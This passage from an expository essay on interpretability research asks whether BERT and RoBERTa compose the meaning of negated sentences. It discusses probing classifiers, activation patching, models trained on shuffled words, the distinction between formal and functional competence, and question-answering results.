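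They also tested a grammatical effect of negation. English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books". The researchers masked words such as "any" and "some" and trained classifiers to use another word's vector to predict which kind was missing. Words inside the scope of the negation were again more informative than words outside it, by 8.7 points for RoBERTa-large, 7.4 for BERT-base, 3.1 for BERT-large and 1.4 for RoBERTa-base. Part of this advantage came from words before the "not", where "any" is normally impossible, so the match with English grammar is only partial. A model could also learn where "any" may appear without learning that "not" turns a true sentence into a false one.

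### Why a trace may have no effect

A classifier shows that information is present in a vector. Whether the model uses that information is a separate matter, as a simplified version of BERT's last step makes clear. Let $h$ be the vector from which the output layer computes its scores, and let $w_{\text{bird}}$ and $w_{\text{tree}}$ be the weights for the two words. Suppose that adding "not" changes $h$ by $u$. The lead of "bird" over "tree" then changes by

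$$\Delta = (w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{tree}}) \cdot u$$

In an invented example, "bird" starts with a lead of 5, which makes it about 148 times as probable as "tree". If $\Delta$ is 0, "not" has no effect on the choice. If $\Delta$ is −2, "not" reduces the lead to 3, but "bird" is still about 20 times as probable. "Tree" becomes more probable than "bird" only if $\Delta$ is below −5. A classifier could detect $u$ perfectly in all three cases. The first case fits a model that records "not" but doesn't use it here, and the second fits a model in which association outweighs negation.

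The classifier can also learn part of the task by itself. Sinha and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it can't have learned English grammar. They then trained classifiers to recover the grammatical links between words in real sentences. On one dataset, the classifiers found 74.2 per cent of the links using this model and 80.4 per cent using a model trained on ordinary text. Most of the 74.2 per cent must therefore come from the classifier's own training and the identities of the words.

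Changing the activity of components inside the model gives better evidence. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a component matters for a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Setting a component's activity to zero is risky, because zero may be so abnormal that it disrupts the network for unrelated reasons. A safer method is to replace the activity with the same component's activity recorded on another input.

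Researchers could record a component's activity while BERT processes "A robin is a ___" and insert it while BERT processes "A robin is not a ___". If BERT then favoured "bird" more strongly, the component had been passing on some of the effect of "not". This would show only that the component contributes to the behaviour. To show that a set of components is sufficient, researchers have to disable or corrupt everything else and check that the behaviour remains.

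### Training on shuffled sentences

The strongest evidence that masked models can do well without composition comes from models trained on scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in every sentence so that none kept its place. They then fine-tuned the model on tasks with normal sentences. Its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points lower than that of a model trained on the same text in normal order.

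The deficit was much larger when the model had to choose a word without fine-tuning. When choosing between a singular and a plural verb, the ordinary model was correct 91.2 per cent of the time and the shuffled model 59.0 per cent. Fine-tuning had apparently supplied much of the missing information about word order. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks.

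In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled model still had some information about word order. The shuffling took place before words were split into tokens, so the pieces of a longer word stayed together in the right order. Short sentences also kept some neighbouring words together by chance. A classifier using the shuffled model's vectors could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the ordinary model and 50 per cent for a model trained without position information.

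They also tried harder tasks. One uses sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the model must work out who "he" is. "Sid" and "Mark" are equally plausible explainers, so only the word order shows who explained the theory to whom. The table gives accuracy on three tasks after fine-tuning:

| Task | Ordinary text | Shuffled text | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
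| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% |
| Who is "he"? | 73.5% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

On the pronoun task, the shuffled model did no better than the model without positions. Across this and several other tasks that depend on context, Ravishankar and colleagues found an average gap of 8.1 points between ordinary and shuffled training.

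The gap may be small on so many other tasks because, as Papadimitriou and colleagues point out, the words in most sentences already reveal who did what. People can usually identify the subject and object without seeing the words in order. Ordinary sentences are therefore a weak test of whether a model uses word order.

Sinha and colleagues' experiment thus weakens the argument that models must compose meaning because they do well on language tasks. It gives much less support to the claim that ordinary masked models don't compose. A model trained without normal word order can pass many of these tests, but a model trained on normal sentences may pass them in a different way. The 32-point difference in choosing verbs suggests that the model trained on normal sentences learns something more.

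### Is negation a matter of language or of thought?

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The paper bases this distinction on evidence from the human brain. People with severe damage to their language abilities can sometimes still play chess and do arithmetic, and the brain areas that respond to sentences don't respond to such tasks.

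"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" warns against concluding that a model is bad at language because it is bad at thinking. Ettinger attributes BERT's low accuracy on role reversal partly to weak knowledge of events. That would count as a failure of functional competence, the ability to use language in the world.

However, the distinction between formal and functional competence doesn't explain away BERT's answers about robins. Mahowald and colleagues count deriving meaning from words and their combinations as *formal* competence, and factual knowledge as functional. BERT preferred the right category in all 18 of Ettinger's simple affirmative sentences, so it had the necessary facts. Its failure on the negated sentences came either from how it handled "not" or from using a fill-in-the-blank test to measure the word's effect.

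Negation is an awkward case for Mahowald and colleagues' conclusion that large language models have largely mastered formal competence in English. Their evidence is mainly about grammar, such as models' preference for "The truck has clearly tipped over" over "The truck has ever tipped over". They acknowledge a similar case, in which models recognise the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but may fail to infer that the semantics has improved when the syntax has. They treat this as a failure of functional competence, although it is hard to see where understanding the construction ends and reasoning from it begins.

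Hanna and colleagues looked for the same division in five language models. For each of ten tasks, five formal and five functional, they found a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform the task. The formal circuits had little in common with the functional ones or with one another. However, a circuit for one formal task performed other formal tasks better than it performed functional ones. These results show some sign of a division, but not of a single grammatical mechanism, so a model's success with verb agreement is weak evidence that it can combine "not" with a sentence.

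### Questions instead of blanks

If the trouble lay only in predicting words, it should largely disappear when a model has to answer a question about a passage. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci fine-tuned three masked models on CoQA, a collection of conversations about short texts. A program picked out the questions whose answers fell within the scope of a negation, and compared questions that mention the participants in the same order as the passage with questions that change the order. The scores measure how far the words of a model's answer overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 100:

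| Model | All questions | Negated answer | Same order of roles | Different order of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.2 | 72.9 | 83.5 | 80.7 |
| BERT | 76.9 | 68.9 | 78.5 | 76.4 |
| DistilBERT | 66.6 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

Negation lowered the scores by 8 to 10 points, and a change of order lowered them by 2 to 4. These losses are modest compared with BERT's score of zero on the robin sentences, so the critics of cloze tests are right that the task makes a large difference. But models still make errors. One passage describes something that looked like a bird's belly, says that it was not one, and then mentions a floating bottle. Asked what looked like a bird's belly, a model may answer "a bird's belly". Because the negated questions weren't minimal pairs, they may also be harder for reasons other than negation.

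Another of their examples is closer to a controlled test. In a children's story, cereal wins a race in a bowl of milk, and the question is who is a good swimmer. BERT named a person from the beginning of the story. When the researchers replaced "cereal" with "Mark", BERT answered correctly. The structure of the passage had not changed, so BERT could evidently use it when the swimmer was human. This result is consistent with association outweighing composition, though it is only one example.

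Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci gave the models extra training on linguistic tasks, including negation, and their performance improved. They take such improvements as evidence that the original models lacked the relevant representations. But BERT's vectors contain traces of "not" before any such training, so the training may instead have strengthened the effect of information the vectors already contained.

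### From recording "not" to combining it

The claim that association outweighs composition requires evidence that BERT combines the meanings of words. If its vectors only recorded "robin", "bird" and "not" as separate items, there would be no combined meaning for association to outweigh. Without that evidence, this explanation could account for any wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues found a sign of combined meaning in the middle layers of some recent models, and accuracy rose when they interfered with later layers. Together, these results are good support for the claim that these models can compose meaning.

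For BERT, the answer differs between roles and negation. Its later layers represent "onion" as a subject or an object according to its position, regardless of the role onions usually play. This is a step towards composition, even if it has little effect on the choice of a verb. With negation, BERT-large responded in nearly the same way whether two sentences were about one person or two, so it gave no sign of applying "not" to the right statement. RoBERTa-large did much better on that control. It therefore remains plausible that BERT doesn't reliably compose negated sentences, but the evidence doesn't extend to masked models in general. It also doesn't show that BERT's architecture cannot compose them, since extra training reduced the errors.

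A prediction that seems to be based only on the individual words in a passage doesn't prove that a model can't compose meaning either. In her talk, Ettinger described an experiment with a passage about a football player who enjoys "a good game of ___". People's N400s were smaller for "baseball" than for "monopoly", although neither was the expected word. The participants could understand the passage, but Ettinger reproduced the same pattern by averaging the vectors of its words, a method that can't compose meaning.

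A more decisive test of BERT would remove the stored associations. One could give it "The box holds a coin or a key. It does not hold a coin. It holds a ___", along with a version without the negation and versions that swap the two objects. Nothing about boxes favours coins over keys, though the repetition of "coin" in the prompt still favours that word. If BERT reliably switched to "key" when the negation was present, its failures on the robin sentences would probably come from the strength of the association. If it kept predicting "coin", researchers would still have to suppress the copying inside the network to find out whether it had also computed "key".
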